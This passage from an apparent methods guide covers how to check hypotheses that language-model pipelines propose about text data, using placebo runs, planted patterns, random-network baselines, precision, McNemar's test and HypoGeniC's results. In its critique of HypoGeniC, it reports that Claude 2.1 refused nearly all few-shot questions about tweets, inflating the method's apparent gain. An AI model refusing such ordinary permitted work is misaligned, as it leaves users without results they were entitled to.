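Ludwig and colleagues recommend several ways to avoid leakage:

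- Use a model with fixed, published weights and test it on texts that appeared after its release.
- Use confidential texts that were never public.
- Draw a random sample from a known collection, so that being in the sample says nothing about whether a text was in the training data.

Random sampling gives a fair estimate of how the model performs on a collection, but it doesn't show where a hypothesis came from, because the model may have been trained on the whole collection. New or confidential texts are more useful for that because the model can't have memorized them, though its hypotheses can still come from research on similar texts.

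### When the origin matters

Often it only matters whether the data support a hypothesis. A travel website that wants to filter out fake reviews needs hypotheses that hold for its reviews, whether or not the model guessed them. The same goes for an engineer who wants to know whether a new AI model asks more clarifying questions than the old one. If hypotheses that the model writes without seeing the texts do as well as those it writes after reading them, it may even take less work to ask for a long list of guesses and test them all.

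The origin of a hypothesis matters when a researcher claims that a pipeline discovered it from the data. The researcher should then show that the model wouldn't have proposed it without the data. One way is to run the proposer many times without texts and check whether the hypothesis is among its suggestions. If it is, the data confirmed the hypothesis, but the pipeline didn't discover it.

A language model can help with the matching. In a check of HypoBench's scoring, GPT-4o and human annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether two hypotheses concerned the same feature, compared with 92% between two people.

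The origin of a hypothesis also matters when the goal is to find something unexpected. A safety team looking for unknown behaviour in thousands of transcripts gains little from a list of problems it could have written itself, even if every item is true. For this team, a pipeline has failed if it produces the same hypotheses with and without the transcripts.

However, a hypothesis that no one would have guessed isn't necessarily more reliable. Few people would predict the link between "I ask unanimous consent" and Republican speakers, so it almost certainly came from the speeches. But Sengupta and colleagues found that the phrase is associated with the majority party, and that its link to Republicans reverses in other sessions of Congress.

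## Measuring a pipeline's error rate on data with a known answer

A researcher can measure how often a pipeline makes mistakes by running it on data with a known answer, even though nobody can look up whether a particular hypothesis it produced about the hotel reviews is true. In a placebo run, the labels are random, so every pattern the pipeline accepts is false. In a planted-pattern run, the researcher adds a real difference to the data and checks whether the pipeline finds it.

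### Placebo runs

For a placebo run on the hotel reviews, the researcher shuffles all 1,600 labels. Each label is now unrelated to the review it's attached to, though 800 reviews are still labelled "deceptive". The researcher then reruns the pipeline, from splitting the data to the final test on held-out reviews, and counts the hypotheses that pass.

Shuffling the labels only for the final test would take less compute, but it would hide mistakes made earlier in the pipeline. For example, if the proposer accidentally saw some of the held-out reviews, too many false hypotheses would pass, and only rerunning the whole pipeline with shuffled labels would reveal this. Duplicate texts need the same random label, or the placebo run will miss the errors that duplicates cause.

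Suppose the real run tests 20 hypotheses at the 5% level and accepts six. The researcher then does 19 placebo runs, each with a new shuffle:

| Hypotheses accepted | Number of placebo runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7 |
| 1 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |

The placebo runs accepted 18 false hypotheses, about one per run. Probably about one of the six hypotheses from the real run is false too, though the placebo runs can't show which. To find out whether the whole result could be luck, the researcher calculates

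*p* = (1 + number of placebo runs at least as good as the real run) / (1 + number of placebo runs)

None of the 19 placebo runs accepted six or more hypotheses, so *p* = (1 + 0) / (1 + 19) = 0.05. If one had, *p* would be 2/20 = 0.10. The added 1 counts the real run. If the real labels meant nothing, each of the 20 runs would be equally likely to accept the most hypotheses, so the real run would do so one time in 20. Without the added 1, *p* could be zero, which no finite number of runs can justify. A p-value of 0.05 requires at least 19 placebo runs, and 0.01 requires at least 99.

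This p-value applies to the whole list. To test a single hypothesis, the researcher can compare its prevalence difference with the largest difference in each placebo run. If its difference is larger than all 19, the hypothesis has a p-value of 0.05, which already accounts for the number of hypotheses tested.

Placebo runs can't detect confounders or unequal judge errors. Shuffling spreads the paid writers and the TripAdvisor users evenly over both groups, so differences between the two kinds of writer disappear along with any real signs of lying. A judge that mistakes gushing for luxury makes more errors on deceptive reviews, but after shuffling, both groups contain the same mixture of reviews and so have similar error rates. A pipeline can therefore do well in placebo runs and still report false patterns from either source.

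Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, used placebo runs to test an AI agent, GPT-5.2-Codex, on 11 tables of research data. Each table came with a yes-or-no question, such as whether soccer players with darker skin receive more red cards. The agent analysed each table 100 times and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). It also analysed 100 copies in which the researchers had shuffled every column separately. They then measured how much the two sets of answers overlapped:

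overlap = ∫ min(*f*_real(*x*), *f*_shuffled(*x*)) d*x*

Here *f*_real and *f*_shuffled are the distributions of the answers. An overlap of 1 means the agent answers the same way whether or not there is anything to find.

For five tables, the average answer was yes and the overlap was below 0.2, the researchers' limit. For another five, the average answer was no. The remaining table, about class sizes in schools, had an average of 55.8, significantly above 50, but an overlap of 0.28. A table about mortgages had an average of 53.5 but an overlap of only 0.10, so a yes was better evidence there.

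A single run could have produced a yes for any of the 11 tables. When the agent reported a strong relationship in shuffled data, it had either misinterpreted statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the one with the lowest p-value. The researchers also had a second agent estimate how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. On shuffled data, its estimates correlated at only 0.18 with the actual rates, so asking an agent how stable its result is can't replace the placebo runs.

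### Explanations for random numbers

Another way to test a proposer is to give it data without a pattern and look at what it proposes before any checks. In *The Idola Tribus of AI*, Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025) gave five models 724 number series and asked for the regularity in each. (The title refers to Francis Bacon's 1620 claim that people tend to suppose more order in the world than they find.) Some series were regular, such as 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Others were regular except for one number that was off by one, and 100 were random, such as 54, 1, 78, 7, 49. An answer about a random series counted as acceptable if it gave a rule that fit the numbers or said the series was random.

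The models explained every arithmetic series correctly, but on the random series an average of 26.8% of their answers were acceptable. The best model, OpenAI's o3, reached 52.0%. Most of the unacceptable answers were rules that didn't fit the numbers. Some of the explanations from o3 and o4-mini involved atomic numbers, football players, tarot or telephone country codes.

The judge was also o3, so it rejected 48 of its own 100 explanations. Ishikawa and colleagues conclude that o3 proposed patterns it could recognise as false. But the judge's prompt stated how the series had been generated, and o3 didn't have that information when it wrote the explanations.

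An obvious objection is that asking for "the regularity" presupposes that there is one. The researchers therefore repeated the test with an extra sentence that allowed the model to answer that the series was random. These are the shares of acceptable answers for the random series:

| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
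| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |
| Average | 26.8% | 78.0% |

For every model except Gemini, most of the invented rules disappeared when the prompt allowed another answer. Prompts for hypotheses about texts often have the same fault. For example, "What distinguishes these two groups?" presupposes a difference. The prompt writer can easily add that the answer may be "nothing clear".

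The extra sentence can also make a model miss real patterns. In one type of series, the gaps between numbers grew steadily, except that one number was off by one. With the original prompt, o4-mini never called such a series random, but with the new prompt it did so 59% of the time. The study counts "random" as an acceptable answer here, though the series could also be called regular with one mistake. Patterns in texts nearly always have exceptions, so a proposer that is allowed to report no pattern may miss some real ones.

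Results about numbers also may not fully apply to texts, and these models date from 2025 or earlier. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, on written statements. In one task, the models read about good and bad deeds in two animal communities. The larger community had 18 good deeds and 8 bad ones, and the smaller one had 9 and 4, so the share of good deeds was 69% in both. The models then chose a teammate from one of the two. GPT-5.2 chose the smaller community 12% of the time, compared with 46% for people.

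Mai and colleagues interpret this as a false association between the larger community and good behaviour. However, the task offered only two options, and the researchers excluded answers that didn't pick one. Preferring the larger community is also defensible, because there is more evidence of its good record. With a uniform prior, Bayes' rule estimates the share of good deeds at 68% for the larger community and 67% for the smaller one. It is harder to justify GPT-5.2's choices in a control experiment where the larger community had the slightly worse record, with 16 good deeds and 8 bad ones. The model still chose the smaller community only 31% of the time.

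In another task, the models read two short stories about events that might be connected, such as a surge of emails around the time of a promotion decision. They rated the connection from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning "uncertain". People's ratings averaged 4.34 and GPT-5.2's averaged 6.24. When the order of events was evidence against a connection, GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.55. It can therefore respond to evidence, but it overrates the connection when the evidence is ambiguous.

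Nobody seems to have repeated the number-series test with the latest models. The closest evidence is the study by Gunsilius and colleagues, in which newer agents often reported significant effects in data that contained none. The study's prompt was also worded as if there were something to find.

### Random networks as a baseline

Pipelines based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) need a different kind of placebo. The description of an SAE feature gets a high score if a model can use it to predict where the feature is active. A high score seems to show that the feature is meaningful, and researchers can test this by calculating the same score for a placebo network that has learned nothing.

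In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers. They trained autoencoders on the activity of both the original and the random networks and scored descriptions of 100 features from each autoencoder. The scores for the two kinds of network were often similar, especially with larger models. As a control, they also replaced the numbers that represent each word with new noise every time the word occurred. The scores then fell almost to chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to everything.

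The likely explanation is that a random network still receives the same input whenever a word appears. One feature of an untrained network responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Such features are easy to describe, but they only detect a word. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different words:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on word *i*. A feature that responds to a single word has an *H* of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an *H* of 3. In trained networks, *H* rose in the later layers, but in random networks it stayed lower. The noise control also had a high *H*, so this number is informative only together with a good description score.

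Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one version, the direction representing each feature had to stay close to a random starting point. Descriptions of its features scored 0.87 on average, against 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.5 for guessing. This version could still learn a good deal, because the directions could move a little and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally. When they instead fixed at random which inputs each feature responds to, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7.

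Both groups say their results are a criticism of the scores and don't show that autoencoders learn nothing useful. A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* reports that other interpretability researchers thought Heap and colleagues' results were valid but partly caused by the method used to write and score the descriptions. This is hard to settle with planted features. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) compared several other scores with the truth on artificial data, but couldn't do this for description scores because the artificial features have no meaning in words.

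Planting known features in data can still show whether an autoencoder finds them. Korznikov and colleagues generated data from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tested recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and nearly all the features these three recovered were common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Yet all four reconstructed the data fairly well, explaining about 71% of the variation.

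*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* uses a random baseline to check whether repeated training produces the same features. With limited computing power, reconstruction could seem to level off even though features from different runs were barely more alike than random directions.

These results matter less to someone studying hotel reviews than to someone studying the language model itself. A feature that detects the word "luxury" can lead to a true hypothesis about reviews even if the network is random. But a high description score doesn't show that the feature has anything to do with deception, so the hypothesis still needs a test on held-out data. A researcher can also run the whole pipeline with a random network and count the hypotheses that pass. If as many pass as with the trained network, what the trained network learned isn't helping to find patterns.

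### Planting a pattern

A pipeline that never reports a pattern would pass every placebo run, so researchers also need data that contain real patterns to test whether a pipeline can detect them.

For HypoBench, Liu and colleagues created artificial datasets by starting with the answer. In their election task, a language model first lists features that a political post might have, such as opposing tax cuts for companies. A rule then determines from these features which party the writer will vote for. One type of rule gives each party *k* a score:

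score*ₖ* = α*ₖ* + Σ β*ₖⱼ* *z*ⱼ

Here *z*ⱼ is 1 if the post has feature *j* and 0 if it doesn't, and the weights β*ₖⱼ* are random numbers between −5 and 5. The party with the highest score becomes the label. The other type of rule is a small decision tree, such as one that admits students to college only if they have an A in math and at least one publication. A program then inserts the features into templates written by a language model. The proposer receives only the finished texts and their labels.

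Liu and colleagues measure success with the hypothesis discovery rate:

discovery rate = (true features found / all true features) × (average correctness of their stated relationships)

GPT-4o checks whether each hypothesis mentions a true feature and rates from 0 to 1 how correctly it describes the feature's relationship with the label. The discovery rate is the fraction of true features found multiplied by their average rating. If a pipeline finds three of four true features and the ratings are 1, 1 and 0.5, its discovery rate is 3/4 × (1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 = 62.5%.

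Using HypoGeniC, the best model discovered 93.8% of the true hypotheses in the simplest datasets, which had one feature and no noise. Combinations of two features caused little trouble, but the best result with the deepest decision trees was 38.8%. Irrelevant features and random errors in the labels also made discovery much harder. The researchers tested OpenAI's o3 on some of the datasets, where it averaged 52%.

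A high discovery rate can also come from guessing. In the simplest versions of the college admission and shoe sales tasks, models that saw no data recovered more than half of the true hypotheses. The researchers therefore reversed the admission rules so that, for instance, students with an F in math got in. Three of the four models could still find simple reversed rules, but the average discovery rate fell below 15% for more complex ones. Planting a pattern that nobody would guess is the best way to measure what a pipeline learns from the texts.

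### False patterns don't lower the discovery rate

The discovery rate measures how many of the true patterns a pipeline finds, but doesn't penalise it for inventing others. Suppose that a dataset has four true features and that two pipelines each find the same three, with the correct relationships:

| | Pipeline A | Pipeline B |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses proposed | 4 | 20 |
| True hypotheses | 3 | 3 |
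| Discovery rate | 75% | 75% |
| Precision | 75% | 15% |

The missing measure is precision:

precision = true hypotheses proposed / all hypotheses proposed

Someone deciding which hypotheses to believe would much prefer pipeline A. In the simplest HypoBench datasets, which have a single true feature, a list of 20 hypotheses could have a discovery rate of 100% and a precision of 5%. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the discovery rate mainly measures recall, the share of true patterns a method finds, and they combine it with accuracy on held-out texts. But a false hypothesis may reduce accuracy only slightly if the model can ignore it.

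To calculate precision, researchers have to decide how to count several hypotheses about the same feature. They also have to deal with patterns they didn't plan. For example, the templates for one party might be longer, and a hypothesis that describes this would be true even though it isn't on the list of planned patterns. Because artificial texts are easy to generate, researchers can make a few thousand more from the same templates and test any unlisted hypotheses on them.

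### From artificial data to real data

Precision on artificial data doesn't carry over directly to real data, even if the pipeline works equally well on both. If the pipeline's tests accept a share *a* of true hypotheses and a share *b* of false ones, and a share π of the proposed hypotheses is true, then

precision after testing = *a*π / (*a*π + *b*(1 − π))

If a pipeline accepts 80% of true hypotheses (*a*) and 5% of false ones (*b*), its precision is 94% when half of the proposed hypotheses are true, but only 46% when one in 20 is. Researchers choose how many patterns to plant in artificial data, but they don't know what share of the hypotheses proposed for real data is true (π).

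The rates *a* and *b* may also change on real data, because artificial data are usually simpler. When HypoBench expressed the features indirectly, discovery rates fell for all four models. Liu and colleagues regard the artificial tasks as a way to diagnose weaknesses, not to predict performance on real data.

Small details of the artificial data can affect the false-positive rate. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) tests statistical methods for auditing how language models answer rating-scale questions. Its artificial data contained no interactions, meaning cases where two factors together have a different effect from the sum of their separate effects. The paper's own method, analysing individual questions with continuous answers, reported a false interaction in 4.7% of datasets. But real answers are whole numbers, and rounding can create apparent interactions. With rounded answers in a design copied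 from the real study, the rate rose above 5%.

Placebo runs on the real texts avoid much of this problem. Researchers can also plant a realistic pattern by keeping the real data and changing only the labels. Rewolinski and colleagues did this with their tables by calculating new outcomes from the existing columns and adding a chosen amount of noise. As they strengthened the relationship, the agent's answers generally moved in the right direction and became easier to distinguish from its answers on shuffled data.

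The same approach works for hotel reviews. Suppose 400 of the 1,600 reviews contain the word "breakfast". The researcher ignores the original labels, randomly puts 240 of the 400 in group A and 160 in group B, and then adds the remaining reviews until each group has 800. The word now appears in 30% of group A and 20% of group B. The researcher runs the pipeline on many such divisions and counts how often it finds the difference. Hypotheses about coffee may also pass, and they are true of the new groups too, because people who mention breakfast often mention coffee.

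This kind of test also shows how often a method misses real patterns. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, 2026) presents a method for finding the types of task on which a language model makes more errors. The method confirmed no patterns on two benchmarks. But when Repantis planted a pattern in simulated data by making errors 5 to 15 percentage points more likely in one group than in the other, the method rarely confirmed it. The benchmarks could therefore contain differences of that size that the method missed.

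## Using a gain in task performance as the check

Placebo runs and planted patterns measure how often a pipeline makes mistakes, but they don't show which of its hypotheses about the real data are mistaken. Many researchers therefore test whether a hypothesis is useful. They have a model or a person sort hotel reviews into truthful and deceptive, once with the hypothesis and once without it, and compare the number of correct answers. The argument for this check has three steps:

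1. A claim unrelated to the data should not help anyone predict the labels of held-out texts.
2. This claim does help.
3. Therefore, the claim is probably not fabricated.

Step 1 assumes that a hypothesis can help only if it is true of the texts. But adding a hypothesis to a prompt, whether or not it is true, may also make a model read more carefully or answer a question it would otherwise refuse. False statements can also help directly. In *Can Hallucinations Help?* (2025), seven language models made predictions about molecules, either from a standard text notation for each molecule's structure or from a description written by a language model. The descriptions often contained false chemistry, yet those from GPT-4o improved the average score by about 4%.

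This objection is weaker for hypotheses about a whole collection. Each molecule had its own description, so even a false description could contain a clue about that molecule. A hypothesis about hotel reviews is the same sentence for every review, so it can't provide clues about individual reviews.

Step 2 assumes that the improvement isn't luck, that only the hypothesis changed between the two conditions, and that the model used the hypothesis. He and Chen point out that a model can reach the right answer from memory or by guessing even if the hypothesis is wrong.

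Step 3 assumes that fabricated hypotheses rarely produce a gain. Suppose half of the proposed hypotheses are true, the other half are fabricated, and 80% of the true ones produce a significant gain. If 40% of the fabricated ones do too, perhaps because any extra text in the prompt helps, only 67% of the hypotheses that pass are true. A gain also can't show that a hypothesis came from the data, since models can write hypotheses that predict well without seeing any texts.

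### Downstream gain

The downstream gain of a hypothesis is

gain = accuracy with the hypothesis − accuracy without it

Both accuracies should come from the same held-out texts and the same model, with prompts that differ only in the hypothesis. If people do the task instead of a model, the two conditions usually need separate groups, because people can't fully disregard a hypothesis they have already read.

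A real pattern may produce only a small gain. If half of the reviews are deceptive and a model marks a review as deceptive whenever it dwells on luxury, then

accuracy = 1/2 + (*p*₁ − *p*₂)/2

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of deceptive and truthful reviews that dwell on luxury. If these are 30% and 20%, the accuracy is 55%. The hypothesis would help someone who was guessing, but a model that already classified 60% of the reviews correctly would lose five points by relying on luxury alone. A missing gain is therefore weak evidence that a pattern is false.

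### McNemar's test

Since the model classifies the same texts twice, the researcher can compare its answers text by text. Here is an invented result for 300 reviews:

| | Right without the hypothesis | Wrong without the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the hypothesis | 140 | 43 |
| Wrong with the hypothesis | 25 | 92 |

The model got 183 reviews right with the hypothesis (61%) and 165 without it (55%), so the gain is six points. For 232 reviews, the hypothesis made no difference to whether the answer was right. McNemar's test uses only the other 68. If the hypothesis were useless, each of these changes would be equally likely to be an improvement or a mistake. With *b* improvements and *c* new mistakes, the test calculates

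*z* = (*b* − *c*) / √(*b* + *c*) = (43 − 25) / √68 = 2.18

which corresponds to a p-value of 0.029. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the gain on *n* texts is

(*b* − *c*)/*n* ± 1.96 × √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*

or 0.7 to 11.3 points in this example.

If the two accuracies came from separate samples of 300 reviews, the p-value would be 0.14. The paired test is more sensitive because it controls for each item's difficulty, as *MameLoshnLM* (2026) notes in a comparison of two language models on Yiddish. An easy review that the model gets right both times doesn't affect the result. Yan and colleagues used the same test for their hypotheses about Diplomacy-playing agents.

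McNemar's test has several versions. The exact version calculates the probability of the split from coin tosses instead of using the approximation above, and gives a p-value of 0.038 for the 68 changed answers. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The exact test's false-positive rate never exceeded 3.7%, well below the 5% threshold, so it was stricter than necessary and missed more real differences. The approximate version's rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but was never higher than 5.4%.

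They recommend the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, giving 0.038 − 0.009 = 0.029 here. Its false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in their scenarios, and it was almost as sensitive as the approximate version. Some current software still follows the older advice. For example, *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, uses the exact test when fewer than 25 answers change.

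### How HypoGeniC works

HypoGeniC, which Zhou and colleagues presented at a workshop in November 2024, made downstream performance a standard check. It uses accuracy both to choose hypotheses during the search and to evaluate them afterward. Sengupta and colleagues follow it in using accuracy on held-out texts as their main measure, but they also report the number of hypotheses that pass a significance test and the number that experts reject.

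HypoGeniC keeps either 3 or 20 hypotheses in a list called the hypothesis bank. The model writes the first ones after reading ten labelled examples. The program then goes through the training examples one at a time. With the larger bank, the model predicts each example's label using each of the ten hypotheses with the highest rewards, and the program updates their rewards.

The reward is accuracy + α√(log *t* / *n*), as given earlier, with α set to 0.5. After *t* = 100 training examples, a hypothesis that was right on 35 of *n* = 50 has a reward of 0.70 + 0.15 = 0.85. A newer one that was right on 6 of 10 has a reward of 0.60 + 0.34 = 0.94, so it ranks higher despite its lower accuracy. If its accuracy is still 60% after 40 more tries, its reward falls to about 0.76.

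When too many of the leading hypotheses misclassify an example, the program puts it in a separate pool. Once the pool contains ten examples, the model reads them and writes new hypotheses, and the program keeps those with the highest rewards. For instance, if the hypotheses were all about exaggerated praise, they would misclassify many fake complaints. These would collect in the pool and might lead the model to a hypothesis about complaints.

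Zhou and colleagues tried four ways of predicting labels from the finished bank:

- **Best hypothesis:** The model applies the hypothesis with the highest training accuracy.
- **Filter and weighted vote:** The model picks the hypotheses relevant to a text and makes a prediction with each. More accurate hypotheses get more weight in the vote.
- **Single-step adaptive:** The prompt shows several hypotheses, each with training examples that it classified correctly. The model finds the examples most like the new text and applies the hypothesis that goes with them.
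- **Two-step adaptive:** The model chooses a hypothesis in the same way, but applies it in a second prompt.

Only the first measures what a single hypothesis contributes. With the others, a useless hypothesis can stay in the bank without doing much harm.

*HypoEval* (Li, Li and Tan, 2025) later adapted the same loop to predict how people rate summaries and stories. It replaced accuracy in the reward with a term that falls as the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings grows, and it needed only 30 rated texts for training.

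### The original results

Zhou and colleagues used 200 training and 300 test examples for each of four tasks. In the first, which was artificial, the model had to predict which of six shoe colors a customer would buy, and the correct rule was that the shoes match the customer's shirt. The other three tasks used the Chicago hotel reviews, pairs of Upworthy headlines, and pairs of tweets by the same author on the same topic. For the pairs, the model had to predict which headline got more clicks or which tweet got more retweets.

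The main comparison was with few-shot prompting, in which the model saw three labelled examples but no hypotheses. The table shows accuracy in percent:

| Model | Method | Shoes | Hotel reviews | Headlines | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | Few-shot | 75.0 | 51.0 | 60.0 | 0.3 |
| Claude 2.1 | HypoGeniC | 100.0 | 75.3 | 61.3 | 62.0 |
| Mixtral | Few-shot | 79.0 | 56.3 | 55.3 | 48.7 |
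| Mixtral | HypoGeniC | 98.0 | 68.0 | 60.3 | 62.7 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Few-shot | 49.0 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | HypoGeniC | 100.0 | 60.7 | 63.7 | 61.0 |
| Average gain | | 31.7 | 13.9 | 3.3 | 24.9 |

All three models found the rule about shirts. Mixtral still missed a few answers because it sometimes ignored the rule and picked a random color for "variety", so even a complete and correct hypothesis doesn't guarantee a perfect score.

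### Problems with the comparison

The large gain on tweets comes mostly from one faulty baseline. Claude refused to answer nearly all the few-shot questions about tweets, so it scored 0.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. Without Claude, the average gain on tweets is 6.5 points instead of 24.9. Mixtral had the same problem when prompted without examples and scored 2.7%, which inflated HypoGeniC's 30.6-point gain over that kind of prompting. Without Mixtral, that gain is about 16 points. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the refusals inflated both results.

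Zhou and colleagues also tested HypoGeniC with up to 40 combinations of settings (five training set sizes, two bank sizes and four ways of predicting) and reported the highest test score. With 300 test examples, a score near 60% has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from chance alone. If 40 combinations were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about six points too high on average. The real effect is probably smaller because all the combinations were tested on the same examples, but it could still account for the whole gain on headlines.

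The paper's appendix gives an idea of the size of this effect for the hotel reviews. It lists scores for each way of predicting, apparently without choosing the best training set size. The highest scores are 70.0% for Claude, 63.0% for Mixtral and 57.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. With these, the average gain over few-shot prompting would be 9.3 points instead of 13.9.

Even without this selection, many of the differences are too small for the test to detect. The 95% confidence interval around most scores on the real tasks extends about 5.5 points either way. Zhou and colleagues compared these intervals and found significant gains over few-shot prompting only for Claude and Mixtral on hotel reviews and tweets, and the Claude result on tweets reflects the refusals. They might have found more with McNemar's test. Mixtral's five-point gain on headlines means 15 more correct answers out of 300, which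 would be significant if adding the hypotheses changed whether the answer was right on no more than 57 of the 300. The paper doesn't give the paired counts needed to check this.

The prompts differed in other ways too. On the three real tasks, the prompts with hypotheses included instructions to think step by step, while the few-shot prompts included instructions only to give an answer. On the shoe task, the few-shot prompt allowed the answer "unknown", which counted as wrong, but the prompt with the best hypothesis didn't. HypoGeniC also learned from up to 200 labelled examples, compared with three for few-shot prompting. The gains therefore measure the whole method, and some of the improvement may be unrelated to whether the hypotheses are true.

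Zhou and colleagues also calculated how often at least one hypothesis in the bank gave the right answer. This was 88.6% for the hotel reviews, which they take as further evidence that the hypotheses are good. But three random guesses would include at least one right answer 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³), so this result is only weak evidence of the hypotheses' quality.

### Transfer to other models

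A gain is more convincing if a different model also improves when given the hypothesis. The model that proposed the hypothesis may have worded it in a way that triggers its own associations with lying, or the wording may help only because of how that model responds to prompts. A second model is less likely to respond to the wording in the same way, though it may have learned similar associations from similar training data.

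In this test, Zhou and colleagues had each model apply the best hypothesis from every model's bank. These are the results for the hotel reviews:

| Model that wrote the hypothesis | Applied by Claude 2.1 | Applied by Mixtral | Applied by GPT-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 67.3% | 65.0% | 60.7% |
| Mixtral | 69.7% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3% | 62.0% | 57.3% |

The hypotheses worked about as well for other models as for the ones that wrote them. Claude did better with GPT-3.5-turbo's hypothesis than with its own. The scores depended more on which model applied the hypothesis than on which one wrote it. With GPT-3.5-turbo's hypothesis, Claude scored 24 points higher than with few-shot prompting, while GPT-3.5-turbo itself scored only 2 points higher. A small gain can therefore mean that the model is bad at applying the hypothesis, not that the hypothesis is wrong.

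In *Literature Meets Data*, Liu and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B, using hypotheses based on both data and published research. In 20 comparisons, one model applied the other's hypotheses, and in 11 of these accuracy changed by less than five points. The largest drop was 24 points, when GPT-4o-mini applied Llama's hypotheses about how human-written stories differ from AI-written ones. The researchers suggest that models are better at recognising their own writing. If so, Llama's high score with its own hypotheses may have come partly from that ability.

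### Transfer to reviews from other cities

A hypothesis can also help with held-out Chicago reviews but not with reviews from elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on reviews of hotels in four cities, taken from different websites:

| Model and method | Chicago | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1, few-shot | 51.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude 2.1, best hypothesis | 67.3% | 71.7% |
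| Mixtral, few-shot | 56.3% | 49.0% |
| Mixtral, best hypothesis | 61.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, few-shot | 55.0% | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, best hypothesis | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| RoBERTa, trained on 200 reviews | 84.0% | 73.0% |

RoBERTa is a small language model that the researchers trained directly on the labels. Its score fell 11 points on the new reviews, presumably because it had learned to rely partly on words typical only of the Chicago collection. The score with the hypotheses did not fall, which suggests that they describe something more general. This is stronger evidence than the original gain because a gain that came from a coincidence in the Chicago reviews, or from choosing the best setting on the Chicago test, would probably not carry over to the new reviews.

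The single-step adaptive method, which had worked best on the Chicago reviews, did worse on the new ones. Mixtral's accuracy with this method fell from 63.0% to 54.7%. Zhou and colleagues attribute the drop to the Chicago training examples included in the prompt at prediction time. Some of the method's success in Chicago may therefore have come from the examples rather than the hypotheses.

Transfer doesn't rule out every alternative explanation. Liu and colleagues say the reviews from other cities were collected in the same way as the Chicago ones. If people also wrote those deceptive reviews to order, a hypothesis about writing to order would transfer as well as one about lying. General ideas about liars that a model can produce without any reviews can also transfer. GPT-4o-mini classified 55.5% of the reviews from other cities correctly without a hypothesis and 68.7% with hypotheses it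 had generated without any data.

The gain also doesn't appear with every model. Compared with few-shot prompting, HypoGeniC's hypotheses raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on the same reviews from 65.6% to 75.2%, but lowered Llama-3.1-70B's from 68.6% to 62.1%.

### Testing whether hypotheses help people

Testing whether hypotheses help people is a useful further check because people don't share a model's quirks. Liu and colleagues asked paid online participants to identify either stories written by GPT-4o-mini or deceptive hotel reviews. Each person classified 14 texts and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct answer. One group received three hypotheses and the other received none.

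The hypotheses about the hotel reviews were that truthful reviews mention both good and bad points, give specific dates or circumstances of the stay, and describe the hotel in sensory detail. The hypotheses about the stories were that AI uses more elaborate descriptions, makes fewer grammar and punctuation errors, and sounds less conversational.

| Task | Accuracy without hypotheses | Accuracy with hypotheses | Gain in points | p-value |
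|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | 57.14% | 64.58% | 7.44 | 0.04 |
| AI-written stories | 58.86% | 73.05% | 14.19 | 0.01 |

Participants said they used at least one hypothesis for more than 90% of the texts, and all participants found the hypotheses helpful. Accuracy on the hotel reviews without hypotheses was almost the same as the average accuracy of the three students Ott's group tested in 2011.

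The study was small. Liu and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group, but only 25 in the group without hypotheses and 22 in the group with them finished on time and passed the attention checks. These counts match the percentages for the stories. For the hotel reviews, the group with hypotheses probably had 24 people, judging by its percentage. If the p-values are two-sided, the 95% confidence intervals for the gains run from just above 0 to about 15 points for the reviews and from about 4 to 25 points for the stories. Liu and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept.

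They also used their own judgement to choose the three hypotheses, looking for those whose removal most reduced a model's accuracy, so typical hypotheses from the pipeline might help less. Because participants saw all three together, the study can't show which ones helped. One of the hotel hypotheses could be false, and participants could still improve if the other two made up for it.

The group without hypotheses had no list of things to look for, and having a list might make people read more closely whether or not it is accurate. A better control group would receive three equally detailed hypotheses that had failed a test on held-out data. If people given the original hypotheses still did better, closer reading alone couldn't explain the difference.

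## Four checks applied to the same hypotheses about Diplomacy-playing agents

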